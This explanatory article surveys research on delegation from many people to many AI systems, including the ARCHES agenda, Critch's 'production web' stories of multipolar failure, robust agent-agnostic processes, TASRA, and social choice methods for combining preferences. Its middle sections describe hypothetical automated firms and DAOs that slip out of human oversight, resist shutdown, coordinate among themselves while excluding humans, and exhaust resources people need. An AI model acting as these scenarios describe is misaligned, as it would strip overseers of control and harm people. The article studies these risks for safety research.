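# AI systems that serve many people: multi-principal delegation research and the problem of multipolar failure

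## Delegation from one or many people to one or many AI systems

Delegating to an AI system means giving it a task and some discretion over how to do it. A person who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from cups to grams gives it almost no discretion. Someone who tells an AI agent to sort out a phone bill gives it much more, because the agent must decide whom to contact, what to offer and when to stop. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what users expect from such agents, traces this extra discretion to the vague instructions people give them in ordinary language. Responsibility also moves with the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that a delegator assigns authority as well as dividing up the job, and that somebody has to answer for the result.

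Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. They have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which the agent has motives of its own and neglects the principal's. Much AI safety research deals with a machine version of this problem, which is how to build one system that does what one person wants. A system that tries to do what its principal wants is *intent-aligned*.

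Some researchers think that solving that problem would still leave a large danger, because many people and institutions will delegate to many AI systems, and those systems will affect one another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) provided terms for discussing this view. Andrew Critch was then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. The paper examines how various areas of AI research might make human extinction less likely. In 2021 Critch followed with stories about a "production web", a network of competing automated firms that gradually displaces humans. It is disputed whether research on delegation could prevent such an outcome or would only make individual systems behave well, which the stories already assume they do.

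### One or many

Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment". It emphasizes that humans act and are responsible for their actions, and it doesn't assume that an AI system has a point of view. It also extends more easily to multiple people and systems. We can say roughly what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but it is much less clear what alignment with several people who disagree would mean, or whether a set of systems counts as aligned when each serves its own principal or only when their combined effect is good.

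Their labels give the number of human principals first and the number of AI systems second. Critch began using them in a 2018 course at Berkeley because his students kept mixing up different scenarios, he recalled in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

**Single/single** delegation involves one person and one system. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of Pine AI, a service that handles phone disputes for a customer, such as haggling over a bill or cancelling a subscription. The call-centre worker on the other end of the line doesn't change the classification, because it includes only principals, the people the system acts for, and not others it deals with or affects.

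**Single/multi** delegation involves one person and several systems. For example, a traveller might use one agent for flights and another for hotels. If the flight agent moves the departure by a day and the hotel agent doesn't receive the update, the traveller pays for an empty room even though each agent did its own job. Critch and Krueger count systems as separate when communication is plentiful among each system's own sensors, processors and actuators but limited between systems.

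**Multi/single** delegation involves several people and one system, such as an assistant in an office group chat. A manager may ask it to circulate a client file that a colleague wants to keep private. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models this by giving each user *i* a separate utility function *uᵢ*, which scores how good an outcome is for that user, so one action can raise some scores and lower others. Current software is poorly suited to this situation because the interfaces that the paper evaluates feed everyone's messages to the model in a single "user" role, with names attached.

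**Multi/multi** delegation involves several people and several systems. Critch and Krueger give the example of driverless cars. When two of them meet, each has to protect its own passenger and respect the other vehicle, and a city full of such cars can produce a traffic jam that no passenger wanted. The traveller with two booking agents can settle a clash between them by giving an order, but nobody can do that for two cars with different owners. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that belong to different principals, assumes that no principal has authority over the others' agents and that an agent may have reasons to misreport what it is doing. The protocol covers only cases in which each principal has at least one agent of its own. The ARCHES category is broader because it depends only on the number of people and systems, so it also includes a committee that runs a fleet of machines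 together. Competing firms, as in the production web, fit MPAC's narrower description.

### When an institution counts as one principal

Critch and Krueger let an institution count as a "single human" in this scheme if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" that an AI system can model it as one person. They leave when an institution meets this condition as an open research question.

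Whether a firm acts as one principal or several depends on whether its directors agree. If they agree on a strategy, they can instruct a planning system much as one person would. If they disagree about whether to sell the company, the same system has several principals with incompatible wishes and needs some way to weigh them. States are a harder case because a defence ministry and a treasury may sign a contract together but disagree about its purpose, and an election can replace the people whose wishes the system had learned.

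The rule also determines who is left out of the analysis. Treating each of ten competing firms as one principal makes their rivalry easier to study, but it doesn't count employees and small shareholders separately from the firm, and it omits customers and neighbours altogether. A system can then serve "the firm" faithfully while leaving most of the people connected with the firm worse off. If machines also take over management, as in the production web, it becomes unclear which humans are still principals.

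### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger say delegation depends on three human abilities, and they sort the research in every cell by the ability it serves. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down.

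Their example is a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob. She needs to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his building pass if he starts behaving erratically. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described comprehension as information flowing from Bob to Alice, and instruction as information flowing from Alice to Bob. Control is Alice's ability to take the task back when that exchange has broken down.

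All three get harder as the number of people or systems grows, and control is a good example. With several systems, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each one may be unsafe if they all use it at once, just as a hospital can spare one doctor for a sick day but not every doctor on the same morning. With several principals, somebody has to decide who may order a shutdown. Critch and Krueger consider requiring full consensus and letting any one stakeholder order it. The consensus rule lets a single holdout keep a faulty system running, and the unilateral rule lets a single nervous or malicious stakeholder halt a service that others depend on. In the multi/multi case there may be no way to shut down the whole, since each principal can switch off only its own systems, and a firm that does so alone may lose its business to the others.

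Comprehension also changes when more than one person is delegating. Critch asked in the same interview whether a group understands a system when every member does, or only when the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. If the parties are rivals, one may also want to inspect a system that another wants to keep secret.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger argue against settling the single/single case before turning to the others. Their reason is the *multiplicity thesis*, which holds that soon after somebody learns how to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives to increase the number of both people and systems involved. They describe four ways this could happen.

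- Outsiders see how much the system can do and seek to own it or share control of it.
- The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have discussed the matter, perhaps because they did not expect to succeed.
- The creators earn money by selling copies.
- Rival research groups see what is possible and replicate it.

Delegation from one person to one AI system (single/single) becomes multi/single when outsiders or disagreeing creators become additional principals. It becomes multi/multi when copies and imitations add more systems. An ordinary sale can also lead to multi/multi delegation. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined Microsoft hiring OpenAI's language models to summarise thousands of customer complaints. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries, and Microsoft for what it fixes next, but nobody is responsible for the whole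 process.

The thesis is about incentives and doesn't predict how people will respond to them. A government could forbid copies, or the first developer could use its system to prevent anyone else from building one. Critch granted that the second option is logically valid but called it crazy politically and socially, because it would alienate everyone whose cooperation the developer needs. That is a political judgement, and a reader who expects one state or company to gain an overwhelming lead will find the thesis less compelling, but it is hard to dispute for products that firms already sell to the public.

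Critch and Krueger expect research on single/single delegation to help with the larger cases, and they call alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent systems into society. Deployment, however, can make the larger cases harder, because a breakthrough in obedience lets a developer release many systems that serve different customers, although nobody designed them with their interactions in mind. Critch argued in the interview that a company cannot sell a system until it can get the system to do what somebody wants, so the system leaves the laboratory as soon as the company solves that problem, and by then it is too late to study the multi/multi case. But a company can sell a system without solving the problem completely. Customers buy agents that obey well enough to be useful, and Tomašev and colleagues still list badly specified objectives and the exploitation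 of loopholes among the faults that AI delegation has to contend with. If partial obedience is enough for a sale, many systems will be interacting in society before single/single research is complete, which strengthens Critch's case for early work. Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people could manage that situation with treaties and ordinary institutions alone, but they do not choose between them.

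### Twenty-nine research directions

Critch and Krueger go on to describe 29 directions for technical research, which fall across the cells as follows.

| Cell | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Twenty of the 29 have a single principal. The other nine are the most relevant to the production web. In the list below, a *prepotent* AI system is one whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could stop.

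Multi/single:

- **21, privacy for operating committees:** letting overseers discuss a system without the system learning of the discussion or acting on it.
- **22, modeling human committee deliberation:** predicting what a committee would decide after a longer meeting, so that a system can fill gaps in its instructions.
- **23, moderating human belief disagreements:** helping overseers to find and settle disputes about facts.
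- **24, resolving planning disagreements:** finding plans that people can accept while they go on disagreeing.
- **25, shareable execution control:** giving each stakeholder a hold on part of a system's operation.

Multi/multi:

- **26, capacity oversight criteria:** working out what computing power and other resources a group would need to build a prepotent system, so that regulators know whom to inspect.
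- **27, social contract learning:** getting systems to respect the largely unwritten terms on which people and institutions deal with one another.
- **28, reimplementation security:** stopping one party from altering a system in ways that endanger everybody in the interaction.
- **29, human-compatible equilibria:** finding roles in which nobody gains by replacing a human with a machine.

So only four directions are multi/multi, and only two of those, social contract learning and human-compatible equilibria, are about how systems with different principals behave toward one another. Of the other two, direction 26 concerns what developers possess, and direction 28 is about preventing tampering.

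The count exaggerates the neglect somewhat. Critch and Krueger file each direction under the earliest cell where it is useful, so direction 12, on what happens when decision-makers can inspect one another's reasoning, is listed under single/single although it contributes directly to direction 29. They also decline to rank the directions. In a later post, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, Critch scored existing fields by how much they help to prevent extinction-scale catastrophes. Preference learning, a single/single field, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, which is multi/single, got 7, and accountability in machine learning, which is multi/multi, got 8. But interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is single/single and also got 8. He calls the scores entirely subjective, and they are best read as showing where one informed researcher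 would put his effort.

### Tools from game theory and social choice

An *assistance game* is a model of single/single delegation. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, *u*(*a*, *θ*), where *a* is what the two of them do and *θ* is the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible *θ*, revises these probabilities as it observes the person, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. For example, a household robot might be unsure whether its owner wants coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking first reduces the payoff by 0.1. If both drinks are equally likely to be right, guessing is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the robot asks. If the robot assigns probability *p* to the more likely drink, guessing is worth 2*p* − 1, which is better than asking only when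 *p* exceeds 0.95. The machine has no interests of its own, so its only difficulty is that it doesn't know the person's preferences. Learning can solve that problem, but it can't resolve a conflict between two owners who want different drinks from the same pot.

*Social choice theory* studies conflicts of that kind. A social choice rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. For example, three flatmates share a smart thermostat and want 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Taking the average sets it to 21, and taking the middle value sets it to 20. Both rules are defensible, and the preferences alone do not determine which one to use.

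People may also lie about what they want. Under the averaging rule, the flatmate who likes 25 degrees can claim to want 37, which brings the average to 25. The same lie doesn't change the temperature chosen by the middle-value rule. That rule is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no flatmate can gain by misreporting, as long as everyone prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

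When the parties have no shared thermostat and act separately, the basic concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. For example, two firms might use AI agents to draw up contracts. Each firm can keep human review, which is slow but catches errors, or drop it. If only one firm drops review, it takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both lose money to errors. The numbers are invented profits, with Firm A's first.

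| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping is better for A in either case, and by symmetry for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that both drop review and earn 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which they earn 3. This is a *coordination failure* in the broad sense: an outcome that all the parties would rather avoid but that each party's own incentives lead to. (Economists often keep the term for games with several equilibria, where the players are stuck in a worse one and a credible announcement might move them. Here an announcement would not help, since each firm would still gain by breaking its word.)

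In this game, even an AI system that knew its firm's payoffs perfectly and pursued them loyally would drop review. A fine of more than 1 for dropping review would change the game so that keeping it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. A contract with a penalty of that size that both firms could enforce would do the same.

The table also shows payoffs only for the two firms. Harm to people outside a decision or deal is an *externality*. If bad contracts hurt only third parties, both firms might earn 5 by dropping review together, and they would then have no reason to agree to keep it. An enforceable contract between the firms solves the problem in the table but not this one, because the people harmed are not among the players.

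## The production web stories and the research agenda around them

In the production web, automated firms profit from trading with one another while people outside those trades lose the land and water they live on. It is an example of *multipolar failure*, a catastrophe that many interacting actors produce without any one of them being the main cause. Critch (2021) told four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

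The research agenda is older than the stories. ARCHES is dated 11 June 2020, and Critch's ratings of research fields followed on 19 November 2020. The ratings favoured work on many people and many systems, but he gave no concrete account there of how humanity might die out, as the stories later did. Nobody designed the agenda around the steps of the production web, so it may not cover them.

### Seven steps

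The steps below follow the first version, 1a, except for the second half of step 5, which comes from version 1c.

1. Management software works for the firms that buy it. Technology companies sell assistants that analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Rivals must adopt it or fall behind. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, in some firms even the chief executive.
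3. Automated firms trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than firms that wait for people. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need no input from companies outside the web. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
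4. The firms' working objectives become production, in a form their boards cannot read. Each company behaves roughly as if it were maximizing output in its sector. What actually drives it is a large, opaque network of parameters, left over from the period when developers trained the software to produce good business results.
5. Banks and regulators fall behind, or states loosen rules to attract firms. In 1a the companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. In 1c countries with lax rules boom, and stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance.
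6. Dependence and defences make shutdown impossible. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Competition law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and goods are cheap. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives endanger them, the facilities are well defended and supply basic needs.
7. The companies use up resources that humans need. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run short, and machines can do without them.

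Step 2 resembles the game in which two firms decide whether to keep human review of contracts, since each firm gains by automating regardless of what the other does. Both firms in that game are worse off as soon as both drop review, but the harm comes later in the production web. Owners and customers are better off for years, so they have little reason to seek an agreement while it would still be easy to enforce.

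Much depends on step 4, but it gets little explanation. Critch doesn't describe any particular decision by which a company stops serving its shareholders. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that such a company is simply misaligned with its owners.

### What varies between the versions

| Version | What firms automate first | How human institutions fall behind | Pace |
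|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then software engineering | Digital currencies leave auditors without records | Years |
| 1b | Software engineering, then management | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate, and states compete by loosening their rules | Years |
| 1d | Bargaining between companies | Free goods and favourable news coverage delay any response | Months |

Governments try harder to regulate companies in 1c than in 1a, requiring them and their banks to report how they spend money and how their objectives benefit society. But countries with looser requirements attract more business, and when citizens eventually demand a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

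Events move much faster in version 1d. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software to increase the currency's use. Developers use the software to create decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make deals and earn money without human managers. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO builds free solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or new houses so that they won't press for regulation. Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict.

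With that agreement, the three DAOs have solved the coordination problem among themselves, but no human was a party to it. Better cooperation between AI systems would not have helped the people in this version of the story unless somebody had also included them in the agreement.

All four versions end with step 7, whether firms automate managers or engineers first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their customers to something faster.

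### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP. It continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because people can change places within the group without changing where it is going. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to divert that friend alone.

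In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch thinks a robust process probably has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. A company that insists on keeping its human managers negotiates more slowly and loses business to faster rivals until it automates or closes, even if nobody intends that result. Shutting down one dangerous company does little good because its competitors take over its customers.

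Critch warns against treating such processes as agents with their own aims, and he doesn't think they are all harmful. He endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which would use the same kind of pressure to protect people.

Critch applies the idea to war as well. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects one. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people watch the screens with public instructions to retaliate. When one system malfunctions, everybody dies in both versions, because the people in the second do the same job as the machines in the first. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would make this war less likely, but they would leave in place the practice of deterring threats with threats.

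Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, gave a more institutional account of it in a comment under the name tkgilbert. He would explain a multipolar failure less by the conduct of particular firms than by the roles in a market and its structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He concludes that AI firms might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement. That would address the legal gap in step 6, where low prices protect the companies. It might also make step 2 worse, since antitrust law usually tries to increase competition, and competition drives the production web.

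### Changing the agents or changing the competition

There are two ways to explain why humanity dies out in these stories. The *agent-focused* explanation is that many agents each played a significant part. The *agent-agnostic* explanation is that competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. Critch compares the two explanations to chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. His agent-focused remedy is to give all the agents strong preferences against marginalizing or killing humans. His agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to interact. He calls the remedies complementary and "arguably necessary".

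The contract-review game shows why one might need both remedies. If Firm A's AI system refuses to drop human review and Firm B's does not, Firm A loses customers to Firm B, and its owners have a good reason to buy a different system. The agent-focused remedy is therefore unstable unless it covers both firms. A fine works whatever systems the firms use, but somebody has to detect violations and collect it. Detection is easier if the firms' systems report honestly, which is a property of the agents.

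Critch doesn't fully work out the agent-agnostic remedy. He asks for more work on how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and on what would convince the parties that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. He considers the problems in the stories tractable but doesn't try to show that they are.

### An earlier form of the story in ARCHES

ARCHES already uses part of the production web story to motivate direction 16, which concerns AI systems that report to one another and to people in a hierarchy. Critch and Krueger imagine powerful AI systems making large numbers of business deals that enrich their users in the short term. Governments have traditionally relied on communication between people as a record of what businesses do, and deals between machines might leave no such record. A country or company would then have to either slow the deals down so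 that people could report on them or accept a long-term risk of losing control. If some chose the quick gains, pollution or runaway resource use could build up without any authority recognizing it in time.

The proposed remedy is to use AI systems as middle managers that review the systems below them and write reports people can read. If each reviewer can handle ten subordinates, three levels of review cover 1,000 systems. This would make oversight cheaper, so firms and governments would be less tempted to do without it.

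Version 1a starts with a very similar product. AI systems move into management in that story too, but firms buy them to increase profits, and nobody requires the systems to keep people informed. Critch and Krueger anticipate that an institution might leave humans out of the hierarchy to work faster or avoid accountability. The pressure in step 2 therefore also works against the remedy, unless a regulator can require the same reports from every firm.

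ARCHES lists direction 16 under single/multi delegation, so the direction only partly addresses its own scenario. A chief executive can learn what her company's machines are doing from a hierarchy of reports, but the scenario is about the combined effect of deals between many companies. Somebody would have to collect reports from all of them and have the authority to act on the combined information.

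ARCHES also describes an earlier version of step 3's self-sufficient economy, as a risk that Critch and Krueger call economic displacement of humans. In this scenario, autonomous corporations take over manufacturing and finance, and later mining, oil drilling and forestry. Once some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its "trade leverage", meaning it can no longer influence the corporations by refusing to work for them or buy from them. Critch and Krueger expect the resource use and waste of such an economy to be dangerous to humans unless the leading corporations coordinate to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons that don't depend on what humans can produce. They trace the argument to Alan Turing in 1951. Critch also credits the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy"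 of companies that operate without humans and come to disregard human values.

### The ratings of November 2020

The helpfulness scores Critch published between ARCHES and the stories cover ten fields. He also rated each field, again out of 10, for its educational value to people thinking about extinction risk and for how neglected it was. "Zero" in the second column means the field's simplest application involves no human principal.

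| Field | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
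| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Much of the reasoning depends on what Critch calls *governance demands*, meaning social and political pressure for AI technology to have or avoid certain effects on society. A legislature can't easily require something that no engineer knows how to do. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years from discovery, but that position is harder to defend once researchers have published a method. Critch therefore values fields that prepare for rules people will want in the next 10 to 30 years.

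He gives preference learning, which builds models of what people want, 1 out of 10, partly because advertisers and product designers will pay for it anyway. He also thinks that progress in alignment brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems that interact with one another. Critch gives it 2 for usefulness to safety, because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Research on cooperation between separately trained systems might prevent destructive conflicts, but it might also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude humans, as the three DAOs later do in version 1d. Four months after giving this rating, he recommended the field as a promising place to start thinking about RAAPs. The recommendation fits his earlier rating of 6 for the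 field's educational value. He thinks researchers learn a lot there about how hard it is to make groups of systems behave well, even if what they build is not much use for safety.

Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions, and Critch bases its rating of 7 on a forecast. He expects that if aligned systems spread as the multiplicity thesis predicts, society will become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, and algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account. Critch thinks this requires agreed principles for algorithms to obey, and he considers computational social choice the most mature field for working them out, though still far from ready. The forecast assumes single/single alignment and places the danger roughly where step 5 later does.

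The score of 8 for accountability is more speculative, because it rests on Critch's hope that researchers who work on accountable products will come to demand accountable companies. In 2020 a technology company could experiment privately with potentially dangerous AI under virtually no public rules, whereas a pharmaceutical company needed certification to develop synthetic viruses and had to submit to outside audits. Critch gives accountability only 3 for educational value because, he says, the technical field is still highly undeveloped.

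Interpretability also gets 8. Critch believes its most important use may be between institutions, since companies and states that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another and find it harder to cooperate. Side-effect minimization gets 4 because it has focused on accidents, and he considers externalities more important. The hardest externalities to avoid are those that several parties cause together, and courts are better at punishing harm when one party is responsible.

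His discussion of agent foundations, the theory of how agents make decisions, includes a calculation relevant to all of these fields. Suppose AI systems carry out an operation a million times, each with the same independent probability *p* of being safe, and we want a 55% chance that all of them are safe. Then *p*^1,000,000 must be at least 0.55, so *p* must be at least 0.9999994. This means that a kind of deal that seems safe by ordinary standards may still be too risky in an economy that makes millions of them.

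The argument about governance demands fits some steps of the production web better than others. In 1a, auditors can't understand what the companies are doing, and a published technique for producing readable records could support a law requiring such records. In 1c, governments relax their rules because other countries have grown rich by doing so. A better technique could weaken that incentive by making compliance cheaper, but it would not remove it.

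### How the story changed after 2021

Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* classifies society-wide harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Five of its six types begin with a unified group of creators, and they range from AI that has unexpectedly large effects to AI that criminals or states deliberately use as a weapon. The production web illustrates the remaining type, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which no institution is primarily accountable.

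Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case. Trading algorithms from various companies interacted and reduced the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. To explain how a reversal could become impossible, Critch and Russell describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

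In step 4 of the 2023 version, each company instead pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. These objectives are more plausible because many firms pursue them today. They also make the problem less specific to AI, since the software copies aims that people already had and pursues them faster and without supervision.

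Step 6 changes too. People are at first unable to stop the companies, as in the 2021 version, but the story now ends with a decision about when and how to shut them down physically. In the best case, humanity manages a shutdown and endures decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst case, it fights a war with the companies or dies before it can organize a defence. Shutdown is now possible, but part of the obstacle is that people have to agree to endure its consequences.

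Critch and Russell give four conditions for this outcome. First, AI spread while it was helping its users. Second, competition led institutions to hand control to AI, both to speed up their own work and to do business with other fast companies. Third, people could not agree on when or how much to slow down. Fourth, once the web could supply itself, its companies had no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. Critch and Russell mainly recommend new norms of behaviour for the interacting agents and better regulatory foresight and coordination. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from contaminants such as lead that no individual would notice in a single meal. The United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms when they wrote.

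Another variation needs no hidden objective. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots win legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons, and become the majority of consumers and voters. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, and most remaining humans starve. The robots openly pursue their own interests through markets and elections. The story still includes steps 3 and 7, but making companies' objectives readable to their boards would not prevent the outcome. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, because someone would have to hold the power to prevent such a catastrophe, and they consider who that should be a political question.

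### The assumption that markets are efficient

*The 2021 Review Phase*, part of LessWrong's periodic community review of older posts, invited users to consider whether posts from that year were good and how to improve them. This was not academic peer review. One reviewer considered Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI risk scenarios but called it imperfect. When another user asked why, the reviewer said almost all the scenarios assume that a large part of the economy can, and does, always make the most efficient change. The reviewer objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against firms that automate, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors.

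The objection is strongest against step 2, because a bank with loyal depositors or a utility with a local monopoly can keep its human managers for years after cheaper software becomes available. It also applies to step 5, since a large, rich country may be able to keep strict rules even if its economy grows more slowly than its neighbours'. It is weaker against step 3, because the web needs only enough automated firms in a handful of industries to supply one another, and many inefficient companies could survive alongside it for a while.

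The 2023 version does not answer the objection, and in one respect it depends more on efficiency. In it, companies that idealistically keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, and almost every company eventually closes or becomes fully automated. Critch and Russell do not consider customers who would pay extra to deal with people, or laws to protect firms that employ them.

The evidence for robustness has a related weakness. Versions 1a to 1c reach the same ending because Critch wrote them that way, largely by editing a single text. They show clearly what it would mean for competitive pressure to produce the same result by different routes, but they can't show how strong the pressure is or how much friction would stop it. Showing that would require a model in which the pressure can fail, or evidence from industries that have already automated.

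Another participant in the same exchange rejected the emphasis on structure altogether. They agreed that problems can arise without any agent intending them, but thought the biggest dangers come from AI systems with their own goals and that the post distracts researchers from those dangers.

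## Combining many people's preferences into one objective

A company in the production web pursues one objective, although many people own it, work for it or live near it. Similarly, a chatbot's developer trains one model for millions of users who want different things from it. Both are cases of multi/single delegation if several people have a say in what the system aims at. Economists and voting theorists studied how to combine conflicting preferences long before anyone connected the question with AI, and their results limit what a developer can promise.

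### Weighted sums and the choice of weights

The simplest objective for several people is a weighted sum of their utilities:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*x*)

Here *uᵢ*(*x*) is person *i*'s utility from outcome *x*, and *wᵢ* is how much that person counts. The economist John Harsanyi justified the formula in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person chooses between gambles by maximizing expected utility, and that society does the same. He also required society to be indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Everyone in Harsanyi's model faces the same known probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover people who disagree about the facts.

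The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Suppose an office assistant can order either a new kitchen or new chairs. Ana's utilities are 10 for the kitchen and 4 for the chairs, and Ben's are 0 and 5. With equal weights, the kitchen wins by 10 to 9. But Ben's utilities only describe how he chooses between gambles, and doubling them to 0 and 10 describes the same choices. The chairs then win by 14 to 10. If we rescale both people's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, the result is a tie. We can't work out which scale is right from Ana's or Ben's behaviour, so whoever builds the assistant has to make a moral judgement about how to compare their utilities.

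### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow avoided such comparisons by working only with rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
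- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

With three or more options, the only procedures that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

An AI developer has little room to relax the first three conditions. The developer can't control what opinions people hold. A system that gives every response a numerical score automatically produces a complete ranking without cycles. It would be odd to design a system that overrides a unanimous preference, although some training methods do so by accident. That leaves independence, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it has to be weakened to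 avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. A developer who had everyone's utilities on a common scale could escape the theorem by adding them up, but people who compare two chatbot answers don't provide that information.

Dropping the independence condition makes many procedures available, and they give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

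| Rule | How it works | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a third | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then repeat | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Take the majority verdict on each pair and drop the narrowest one if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Each of the three options wins under one of the rules. A developer who combines many people's judgements uses a rule of this kind, even if no one deliberately chose it.

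### Training on comparisons as a Borda count

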